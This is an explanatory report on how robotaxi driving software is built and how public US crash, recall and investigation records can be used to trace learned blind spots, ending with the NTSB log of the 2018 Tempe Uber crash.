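# What public robotaxi safety records reveal about learned blind spots in deployed AI

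## How a robotaxi drives and what a learned blind spot is

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the car are called its automated driving system (ADS). American operators must report crashes and safety defects to public bodies, so outsiders can read about robotaxi failures in more detail than they can about failures of most other AI systems in daily use.

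Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is by far the largest operator. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and it serves the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Amazon's Zoox is far smaller. Its December 2025 recall covered 332 vehicles, including test cars with human drivers, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla has run a service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, according to its March 2026 letter to Senator Edward J. Markey. Cruise no longer adds to its records because its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

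### One manoeuvre, stage by stage

One routine task for a robotaxi is passing a delivery van double-parked in its lane. If the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour on a two-way street, it has to work out that the van is not about to move, wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, cross the centre line, pass the van and return to its lane.

Waymo's cars collect data with three kinds of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar (a laser scanner) measures shape and distance, cameras pick up colours and lettering, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. In the van's case, they detect a flat surface some way ahead, a pair of flashing hazard lights and a speed of zero. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that Tesla relies on cameras alone.

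The car also has to know where it is. Zoox calls this localization and lists it as one of the five functions of its driving software, along with perception, prediction, planning and control, in a text CleanTechnica reprinted as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). Waymo and Zoox both store a detailed map of the streets. Zoox's map holds road rules, speed limits, intersection layouts and the positions of traffic signals, according to an older account, Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. The map can therefore show where the centre line is, but not where the van is. Stored maps may also be out of date, and a car's estimate of its own position can drift, according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST.

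Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, signs and surfaces, and tracks them over time. The van's entry might record only that it is a stationary vehicle, along with its length, width and position. A van waiting at a red light would produce almost the same entry, but the car should stay behind that van. A label such as "double-parked" can therefore determine whether the car waits or drives around.

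Prediction forecasts what other road users will do next. Here it forecasts that the van will stay put, that the oncoming hatchback will arrive in four seconds, and that the courier who has just opened the van's door may step out. In the older Zoox design, prediction works from a top-down picture of the scene that combines perception's output with the map, so anything perception has dropped is also missing from that picture.

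Planning chooses the car's movement based on goals, rules and risks. Here, the car should slow down, wait for the hatchback and then pull out. Control turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. There isn't much time for any of this. Vassilev and colleagues compute stopping distance in metres as s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f), where s is speed in kilometres an hour, r is reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction, a comfortable stop takes about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 on wet (f = 0.25). A car that recognises the van at 40 metres can therefore stop comfortably behind it only if the road is dry.

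*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test what happens when planning and control receive corrupted information from perception. A car crossed an intersection without traffic lights in 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with errors injected. Missed objects, phantom objects and delayed information were among the errors that significantly raised the odds of a collision. Another error type, linear drift, reduced the distance to other vehicles without a significant rise in collisions. The study covered one intersection in an open-source simulator, so its figures don't measure the safety of any company's cars, but the mechanism is general because planning and control act on the information they receive.

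For that reason, both Waymo and Zoox use a second system to check the planned path. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception and can intervene if it finds the path unsafe. Waymo's validation layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It is less clear how well that layer would catch an object the main system missed, since according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main model produces signals for the validation.

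The car does all of this within its operating scope (operational design domain), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is approved to drive. If the car finds no acceptable way around the van, it can call for remote assistance, in which a distant human gives answers or advice but does not steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. An agent might suggest a path around the van, and the car can reject the suggestion. Tesla's staff may also take direct control at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, which is remote driving in the ordinary sense.

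Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose it. The advice is also sometimes wrong. The same document cites a federal finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after receiving an incorrect remote answer.

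### Which parts are trained and which are written

Engineers can build driving software by writing explicit rules or by training a neural network, which means adjusting its internal numbers over many examples until its outputs are good enough. They have steadily come to rely more on training.

Perception was the first stage to use trained models. Waymo's early software had separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and the company has since merged such models into fewer, larger ones. Waymo and Zoox both use trained models for prediction as well. Planning long relied on hand-written rules, but Waymo now uses a single trained component, the World Decoder, both to forecast the behaviour of other road users and to generate the car's own path. The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show both outputs coming from the same box.

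Written rules remain most clearly in the final safety check, which applies fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Even there, they are hard to separate from learned components. Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, describes the perception behind its collision avoidance system as combining "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". Zoox lists control as a function but doesn't say whether any of it is trained.

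Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems around one large network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes a post in which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defends this approach because the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". He also argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure systems of this type could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a high bar favours the company with the longest record.

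The contrast between Waymo's and Tesla's systems is easy to exaggerate. "End-to-end", the usual name for Tesla's approach, is a training method in which error signals flow back through the whole network. A network trained this way can still have distinct parts, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's own model is trained end to end and has three parts: a fast encoder that fuses sensor data into objects, a slower vision-language model for strange scenes such as a vehicle on fire, and a decoder that acts on the output of both.

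Engineers can check whether the van is on the encoder's list of objects, which is useful after a crash. But the encoder also passes the decoder embeddings, strings of numbers whose meanings were set by training rather than by engineers. The decoder may therefore act, well or badly, on information that isn't in the list. Systems like these still have to do both perception and planning, but may no longer use separate pieces of software for them.

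### The learned blind spot

A learned blind spot is a kind of situation that a trained component repeatedly mishandles without signalling low confidence. If different cars on different streets reacted badly to vans with their tail lifts down, that would be a blind spot, whereas a single bad reaction to one van is just an error.

Blind spots arise because trained vision models handle unfamiliar things worse than people do. Vassilev and colleagues call this an open research problem. They write that the only known mitigation is to train on data for every possible road condition, which nobody can collect in full.

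The missing signal of uncertainty is the more troublesome half of the definition. An object detector typically assigns a probability to each thing it finds, and software discards anything below a threshold. The NIST experiments used a threshold of 0.20 for stop signs and recorded any lower score as zero. The next stage then can't distinguish a low-scoring stop sign from an empty roadside. A high score doesn't guarantee that a detection is correct, either. Uncertainty in deep networks is hard to estimate unless the designers have provided for it, so the NIST team ran several publicly available detectors and used their disagreement as a rough substitute.

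Remote assistance is also less effective when the system doesn't detect its own error. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the system contacts an agent when the vehicle encounters an ambiguous situation. A car that wrongly classifies a parked van as queueing traffic with high confidence may not register any ambiguity, in which case it won't contact an agent.

A physically blocked view is a different problem. If a child is standing behind the van and no sensor has a line to her, no amount of training would put her on the list. (Driving fast past a van that might hide a child is still a failure, but a failure of planning.)

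Random sensor faults also differ from blind spots in that they are tied to a particular car, while a blind spot can affect any car in the same situation. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which last until repair, from transient ones, such as a single flipped bit in the data, and intermittent ones, such as a lidar connection that fails at certain temperatures. An investigator might mistake a connection that fails in the heat for a blind spot about summer afternoons until they check how other cars did on the same streets.

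If a company never cleared its system for snow, snow is outside the operating scope, and the first question about a crash in snow is why the car was out at all, and its training comes second. When bad weather is within the scope, the cause of a failure is harder to identify. Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low sun hurt detection most. A failure in fog can come from poor sensor data, a network trained on too little fog, or both.

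### Why the whole fleet has it

A human driver's bad habit stays with that driver, but all the robotaxis in a fleet run copies of the same software. Waymo, for instance, trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then uses them to train the smaller "student" models it installs in its cars. Any gap in what a student model learned is present in every car running that release, from the day it is installed.

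In its December 2025 recall filing, Zoox reported that its cars crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. It estimated that all 332 recalled vehicles had the defect, yet it had identified only 62 instances between 26 August and 5 December, so on most days a given car showed no sign of it. The repair was also fleet-wide, and by 19 December every affected car in use on public roads had new software.

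Waymo's driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model. A blind spot in that model could in principle affect both the car and the tools meant to find the blind spot, though nothing Waymo has published shows that this has happened.

### Perception gap, prediction error, policy error

Failures fall into three classes, depending on where the process from sensing to action went wrong. The van example can illustrate all three, with invented details.

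A perception gap is a failure to detect, correctly identify or keep track of something the car's sensors could register. Suppose the van's tail lift is down at bumper height. Laser pulses bounce off the steel plate, but the perception software detects only the van's body, and the car clips the lift as it passes.

In a prediction error, the system identifies the object but wrongly forecasts its movement or intention. For example, the car correctly tracks the courier as a pedestrian but forecasts that she will return to the van, and it pulls out just as she starts to cross the road.

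In a policy error, the system recognises the hazard but gives it too little weight or chooses the wrong response. For example, the car detects an oncoming bus and predicts its path accurately, but pulls out anyway and stops across the centre line.

In each case, a bystander would see much the same thing, a car that drove around a van when it should have waited. Assigning a failure to a class therefore requires evidence of what the system had registered and when. A learned blind spot can cause any of the three classes of failure, since a trained planner can misjudge a kind of situation as consistently as a trained detector can.

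Public filings rarely show whether the part that failed was trained. Zoox's report 25E090 gives several causes for the lane crossings, among them "mislabeled double parked vehicles" and "unexpected routing changes". Given how these companies build perception, the mislabelling was probably a trained classifier's mistake. But the form names the component only as "ADS Software", and the same description could fit a hand-written rule that counted any vehicle as double-parked after a set number of seconds at rest. An earlier Zoox recall report, published by NHTSA (2025) as 25E037, describes cars that might set off "without continuing to detect" a person lying beside them. This is a perception gap, but it could have come from either a neural network or a written rule about when to stop tracking an object.

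Calling a blind spot "learned" is therefore often an inference from how a company says it builds its software and how the failure repeats. The remedy rarely helps confirm that inference. For the lane crossings, Zoox reported "a software update", which could mean a retrained network or a changed line of code.

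## What the public records contain and leave out

Robotaxi companies write most of the public record of their own failures. They send crash and recall reports to NHTSA, and crash reports to the state of California. Government investigators write the rest, usually later and about far fewer events. How much an outsider can learn about the cause of a failure depends largely on which of these documents exist for it.

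### Crash reports

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 to learn quickly of crashes that might point to a safety defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's older rules produced reports only once a quarter, only after someone had alleged a defect, and without identifying which cars had automated driving.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it, of which there were 106 in May 2026. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes impacts that don't involve the robotaxi, if its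 steering or braking allegedly contributed to them.

Deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news report it has not verified. The table compares them with the previous version's deadlines, which took effect on 15 May 2023 according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). A vulnerable road user is anyone not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists count. "Monthly" means by the 15th of the following month.

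| Outcome of a robotaxi crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a struck vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Air bag deployment or a tow-away | Five days | Five days |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the robotaxi struck something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly |
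| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the robotaxi | Monthly | No report |

A gentle rear-end collision with a robotaxi may therefore not appear in the federal data. Leaving it out is reasonable if the other driver was simply careless, but if the robotaxi had braked for something that wasn't there, a series of such collisions might be the best outward evidence of the fault. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the amendment dropped some reports while doing little about underreporting. NHTSA defended the longer deadline on the grounds that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that companies tend to phone in the most serious crashes at once.

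The thresholds did not change in 2026. NHTSA asked for comments in March and received 14. In May it decided to keep the order unchanged while it sought a three-year extension of its permission to collect the data.

The company enters the car's make, model and software version on a standard form, along with its speed and movement, the object it collided with, the type of road, the weather, the damage and the worst alleged injury. It states whether the car was within its operating scope and who, if anyone, was operating it, and describes the crash in a free-text narrative. The form has no field for what the car detected, what it predicted or which path it planned.

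Reports also tend to stay as the company first wrote them. NHTSA estimates that only 4% of five-day ADS reports will need an update. A company must update a five-day report if it receives materially new information about certain fields, but it doesn't have to look for that information, and it doesn't have to update reports of crashes on the monthly track. Updates can still matter. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a Waymo report from early 2026 whose second version changed only the type of automation engaged, from driver assistance to ADS. NHTSA sorts its public data into separate files by that entry, so anyone who had searched only the ADS file before the update would probably have missed the crash.

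Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports on an October 2023 crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. A crash narrative can therefore omit the most important event, and a reader with no other source would not notice.

The data also omit mileage and fleet sizes, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such reports are useful for spotting incidents but weak for comparing companies. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, who heads the insurers' research institute IIHS, says the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. He holds this view even though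 his institute's study found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers.

### A close reading of report 30270-14977

Waymo's report 30270-14977 shows how much a detailed narrative can leave open. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) reproduces the text and data fields, with a link to the official source. (The site adds a list of 48 vehicles that match the visible part of the identification number. That is its own work, and it does not identify the car.)

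At 10:01 on a cloudy morning in May 2026, a Waymo car with no human operator was travelling west in the rightmost lane in Austin. It stopped at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic, then drove in after the cross traffic had cleared. One of the officers directed a southbound passenger car into the intersection. The Waymo slowed to yield, and the passenger car's front left hit the Waymo's front right.

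This is enough to sketch the collision. A southbound car comes from the right of a westbound one, which fits the points of contact. The data fields also list a speed of 8 miles an hour and no reported injuries. Both cars were towed, which is why such a slow collision went onto the five-day track. Waymo answered "Yes" to the question about operating scope, so it considered the scene one its system was approved to handle.

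The narrative is compatible with four explanations of the cause. The system may have detected the officers but classified them as ordinary pedestrians, and so treated the intersection as a normal stop, which would be a perception gap. It may have identified the officers' role but predicted that the southbound car would stay put, which would be a prediction error. It may have detected a signal to wait but given it too little weight, which would be a policy error. The officers may also have waved both cars forward, in which case the software may have made no mistake before the robotaxi entered the intersection.

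Waymo's phrase "After cross traffic cleared" gives the order of events, but a reader can easily mistake it for the reason the car moved. "Slowed to yield" implies that the system had detected the passenger car before contact, but not how long before. Waymo does not mention what the traffic lights were showing, whether any officer had signalled to its car, or whether the car had requested remote assistance. The entry "None" for operator doesn't rule out remote assistance, because it concerns who was responsible for the driving, and an agent who only gives advice may not count.

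To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need a recording of what the system detected and predicted in the seconds before the robotaxi started moving. Without one, they could look for a recall report or federal investigation that covers the same behaviour.

### Redacted narratives

A company can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, the answer about operating scope, and the narrative. To do so, it ticks a box, brackets any confidential words in the narrative, and sends the agency's lawyers a request with reasons. NHTSA then withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on the claim. A redaction label in the data is therefore evidence that the company made a claim, not that NHTSA agreed with it, as the agency explains in *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), its guide to the data fields used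 before the amendment.

NHTSA adds its own redactions to protect personal information. It removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, and it replaced the street names in the Austin report with "[XXX]".

For most of a year, Tesla was the only ADS operator to use confidentiality claims to redact every crash narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It released all 17 narratives in May 2026. In Electrek's reading, the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

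While the narratives were hidden, at least two of the crashes looked like collisions caused by the driving software, but a remote operator had been steering. In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. No passengers were on board either time, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

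The structured fields would not have corrected that impression. Electrek (2026) found that the report on a later crash in Houston was the first of Tesla's 22 ADS reports to list a remote operator. The others listed somebody in the car or left the field blank. The Houston entry alone doesn't prove that somebody was driving from a distance, because the "Remote" category in NHTSA's older field guide includes people who can only assist.

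Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives were still public in the autumn. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026. The crash was filed as a collision with "other fixed object", but the narrative shows that the object was a pothole, which the car drove over at about 29 miles an hour near a work zone. One of the car's two riders allegedly sought medical care.

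Tesla's change of practice seems to extend only to its robotaxis, not to its reports on driver assistance, where a human in the car remains responsible for driving. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes that involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes, with the reasons redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with redacted federal records in November.

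### Recall reports

Under 49 CFR Part 573, a company must file a recall report with NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles or equipment have a safety defect. This applies even if the company owns every affected car and can update them remotely. Because the deadline runs from the company's own decision, a failure can recur for months before any recall report exists.

The report gives the number of vehicles recalled and the estimated share with the defect, and it describes the defect, its risk and the remedy. It also includes a chronology of the events that led to the recall decision, which is often the most useful part for someone investigating a blind spot. The chronology can show when the company first noticed the behaviour, how many more cases it found, and whether NHTSA had already been asking questions.

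A recall report reveals more about the cause than a crash report does, because the company has to describe what is wrong with the product as well as what happened in one incident. But the company still chooses the level of detail, and it doesn't have to explain whether a neural network or a written rule was responsible. Zoox didn't specify which in its report on its vehicles' lane crossings.

A recall report also covers a type of behaviour, and rarely a particular crash. An intersection crash and a later recall for similar behaviour may share a cause, but an investigator still has to check that the software version and the circumstances match.

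### Federal defect investigations

NHTSA can investigate without waiting for a recall. Its Office of Defects Investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation (PE), in which it collects reports and questions the company. If the evidence warrants it, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis (EA), which examines the design and data in more depth. An investigation may end with no action or with a recall, and companies often file the recall before the agency formally asks for one. If the behaviour seems to continue after a recall, the office can open a recall query (RQ) to check whether the remedy worked.

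Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026 a petitioner alleged that Tesla robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones, and supplied three video links. On 9 October NHTSA opened a defect petition (DP), *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant the request. A DP is an early sign of concern and doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the allegation to be true. NHTSA uses an audit query (AQ) to examine compliance. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is an AQ into how Tesla certified a car without a steering wheel or pedals, which has little to do with how the software drives.

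Each case opens with a short public summary. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the summary for Waymo's school-bus case, lists a media report as the source of the allegation, about 2,000 vehicles, one incident and no crashes. It describes the car's path around the bus in some detail but gives no cause, as one would expect on the first day of an investigation.

The agency's questions to Waymo reveal more about what evidence exists. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for video of each incident, synchronised with the paths the system had planned, the movements it had predicted for other road users, and their speeds. If that did not fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of perception and anything else that had influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked for video of any remote assistance and for the number of times each car had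 encountered a stopped school bus, exposure data that outsiders lack.

An investigator could use such material to tell a perception gap from a policy error. The public may never see it, because companies can claim confidentiality for their answers here too, but the letter at least shows which recordings to ask about.

### The NTSB and California

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates selected accidents and other events, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It can't order a recall, and its reports can take a long time, but it publishes facts that companies seldom volunteer. For example, it published the question that a Waymo car sent to remote assistance after stopping for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove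 on. The system had identified the right possibility, and a human gave it the wrong answer. A standard crash form has no place for either fact, and this event didn't require a crash report because there was no collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report collisions within ten days. Its form, OL 316, applies to any damage, injury or death, with no minimum cost, so it can include minor contacts that the federal data now leave out. Like the federal form, it records the circumstances of a crash but not the system's internal state. The state has since adopted rules that expand safety reporting, Lin and colleagues note, so older and newer filings need to be treated separately. The DMV's disengagement filings cover interventions during testing and are a poor guide to any particular crash in service.

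Permit actions can reveal more because the orders record the regulator's reasons for acting. The DMV can suspend a company's permission to test or deploy cars, while a separate state body, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses companies to carry passengers. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The reasons in such an order may concern a company's candour as much as its software.

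### Failures that never become crash reports

A robotaxi can run a red light, speed past a school or drive on the wrong side of the road without leaving a crash report, as long as no crash results. This is probably the largest gap in the data for studying blind spots, because the same fault may or may not lead to a collision depending on who else is nearby.

Such events reach the record in other ways. Camera footage and reports from the Austin school district drew attention to Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and a media report prompted the federal investigation of the same behaviour. NHTSA inferred from a single incident that others were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The evidence for the Tesla school-zone petition came from bystander video. Companies can also find cases through their own monitoring, as Zoox did with the 62 lane crossings in its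 recall report. Police are another source, and NHTSA asked Waymo for citations and similar letters from law enforcement and school districts.

All of these routes favour behaviour that people can see and recognise as wrong. A school bus camera records a car that passes illegally, but nobody is likely to film a robotaxi that failed to detect a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement. Only the company could find that failure, by searching its own logs.

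Much less information is public outside the United States. No Chinese authority publishes records of individual crashes as NHTSA does, although Chinese companies run some of the world's largest robotaxi services. When a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025, the public learned of it from video and news coverage, with no official filing to check them against. In Europe, the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is sealed, according to Popa.

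### Where to look first

The best place to start searching depends on whether there was a crash. For an event in the United States, the following order is practical.

1. For a crash, start with the data files on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, and filter by company, city and month. Report numbers begin with a company code, such as 30270 for Waymo and 13781 for Tesla. If the crash is missing from the ADS file, it may be in the driver-assistance file or the one for unknown systems. Crashes before 16 June 2025 are in the archive.

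2. Collect every version of the report. Updates keep the same Report ID and receive a new version number. The Same Incident ID links reports by different companies on one crash, and the Same Vehicle ID links crashes of one car. NHTSA warns that both can be wrong or missing if the company entered a faulty vehicle number.

3. Pin down the date and place. For Waymo's crashes, the company's own safety data fill in much of what NHTSA removes. Release notes from Waymo (2025) describe a download that gives the unredacted date, location and zip code for each federal report number. With those, an investigator can match the crash to a police report, a California filing or local news coverage.

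4. Search NHTSA's investigations by company and behaviour. For an event without a crash, this is the place to begin, along with the NTSB's case pages. An investigation number combines the type of case, the year and a serial number, so PE25013 is a preliminary evaluation from 2025. The information request may lead back to individual crashes, since NHTSA asked Waymo to supply the crash report number for each related incident.

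5. Look for a recall filed after the event. In a number such as 25E090, the first two digits are the year and the E stands for equipment, the category that includes driving software. The chronology may name the investigation that preceded the recall, and a later recall query will identify the recall it is examining. If no number connects a crash to a recall, the software version, the dates and the described behaviour are the only links, and a match between them is circumstantial.

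## Working out which part of the system failed

The same kind of crash can result from a failure in almost any part of the driving software. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into the car ahead. It may have failed to detect that car, failed to forecast the sharp braking, forecast the braking but planned no response, or applied its own brakes too late. An investigator therefore has to look for evidence about each of these stages in order.

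### Eight questions to put to a file

| Question | Wording that helps to answer it | Code "cannot be determined" if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the sensors register the thing? | Distances, lighting, weather, an obstruction, a sensor fault | The file gives no positions or line of sight |
| 2. Did the system detect it? | "Detected", "did not detect", a time of first detection | The file describes only how the car moved |
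| 3. Did it identify it correctly? | "Classified as", "mislabeled" | The only name for the object is the report writer's own |
| 4. Did it keep track of it? | "Lost", "reclassified", "without continuing to detect" | The file covers a single moment |
| 5. Did it forecast the movement correctly? | "Predicted", "expected" | The file gives the real movement but no forecast |
| 6. Did it give the hazard enough weight? | A planned path or braking decision, with proof of earlier detection | Nothing shows that detection came before the decision |
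| 7. Did the car carry out the chosen action? | Commanded braking or steering set beside the actual movement | The file gives only the actual movement |
| 8. Did a human answer change the outcome? | The question sent, the reply and the time of each | The file doesn't mention remote assistance either way |

A "no" to question 2, 3 or 4 points to a perception gap, a "no" to question 5 to a prediction error, and a "no" to question 6 to a policy error. If the sensors had no view of the thing, the investigator can skip to question 6, because the car may still have been going too fast for what it could see. A "no" to question 7 means a fault in control or in the car's mechanical parts, which none of the three classes covers. The investigator records a "yes" to question 8 alongside the code assigned to the software, not in place of it. In the Austin school-bus case of January 2026, for example,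 the car sent an apt question and a human answered it wrongly, so a single code would leave out one of those two facts.

Recall reports sometimes answer one of these questions directly, but crash narratives seldom do. Zoox's phrase "mislabeled double parked vehicles" answers question 3, and its phrase about cars setting off "without continuing to detect" a person answers question 4. If a company writes in a crash narrative that its car struck a pedestrian, "pedestrian" is the writer's word, and the software may have classified the person as a bicycle or not detected them at all. Verbs need the same care, including "slowed to yield" in Waymo's report on the Austin intersection crash.

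It helps to mark each answer as stated or inferred, and to enter "cannot be determined" as its own code instead of leaving a blank. That will be the correct code for questions 3 to 6 in most crash reports.

The first "no" on the list isn't necessarily the cause, so an investigator also has to show that the error affected the driving. Wan and colleagues point out that many errors inside the software have no such effect. For example, a detector may miss an object that is still far away, or the tracking software may fill in for a missed frame.

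### The counterfactual test

To find out whether an error mattered, correct that one stage, leave the rest as it was, and ask whether the failure still happens.

Wan and colleagues built a tool that does this for simulated crashes. Suppose we rerun the scene with perfect output from every stage in a set S. Let V(S) be 1 if the violation still occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The original run corrects no stages, so V(∅) = 1. A stage c counts as a cause if V({c}) = 0, meaning that correcting that stage alone prevents the violation.

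The simulator holds the true position and future path of every object, so the tool can replace the real output of perception, prediction or localization with perfect output. For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. Planning has no such substitute because no perfect planner is available. The tool therefore starts by correcting everything except planning, and if the violation persists, it attributes the violation to planning. If the violation disappears, the tool corrects perception, prediction, control and localization one at a time and returns the first component whose correction removes the violation. In tests on known bugs and deliberately injected faults, it identified the right component every time.

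In a real failure, more than one stage may pass. If the car classifies the courier who steps out from behind the double-parked van as a bollard, it will forecast that she stays put. Perfect perception would prevent the crash, but so would a perfect forecast, because a perfect forecast is her true path, however perception classified her. V is 0 for both stages, although only perception made a mistake. V is also 0 for both when each stage makes its own mistake and the crash would not have happened without both. In either case, a tool that stops at the first stage to pass will name perception only because it tests perception first.

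The reverse also happens. If each of two faults would have caused the crash alone, correcting only one would not prevent it (V({a}) = V({b}) = 1), but correcting both would (V({a, b}) = 0). An investigator who corrects only one stage at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither was at fault.

*ROCAS* (2024) describes a similar tool that changes the software's settings and the physical scene instead of replacing whole stages. In one simulated crash, the other car's speed was 0.98, under the 0.99 threshold for treating an obstacle as stationary. Raising the speed to 1.2 or lowering the threshold to 0.50 avoided the crash. The tool attributed the crash to the prediction stage, but the cause was a threshold written into the software, not a trained network. A code that names only the stage that failed therefore doesn't establish that a blind spot was learned.

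Outsiders can't rerun a company's software, so they can only do the test by working out what the documented rules would have produced if one of them had been different. To do that, they need a file that includes both the rules and the timings.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system engaged and a human operator in the driver's seat. The software is long obsolete, but the crash is still the best case to practise on because the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, HAR-19/03) gives the fullest public log of what a driving system detected and forecast before a crash. Later filings rarely include a comparable log.

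| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and travelling along the left lane |
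| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering round no longer possible; braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Gentle slowdown planned; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Uber's software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and from the goal it assigned to that type of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A newly classified vehicle or bicycle could receive the goal of travelling along its lane. An object classed as "other" received no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each switch therefore erased the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways. As she walked across both lanes, the forecasts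 alternated between an object standing still and one travelling up the next lane.

The software also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. One passage of the report treats these two faults as one and attributes the missed classification to the lack of a crosswalk. The analysis chapter separates them and is more reliable, because the software assigned goals only after it had classified an object.

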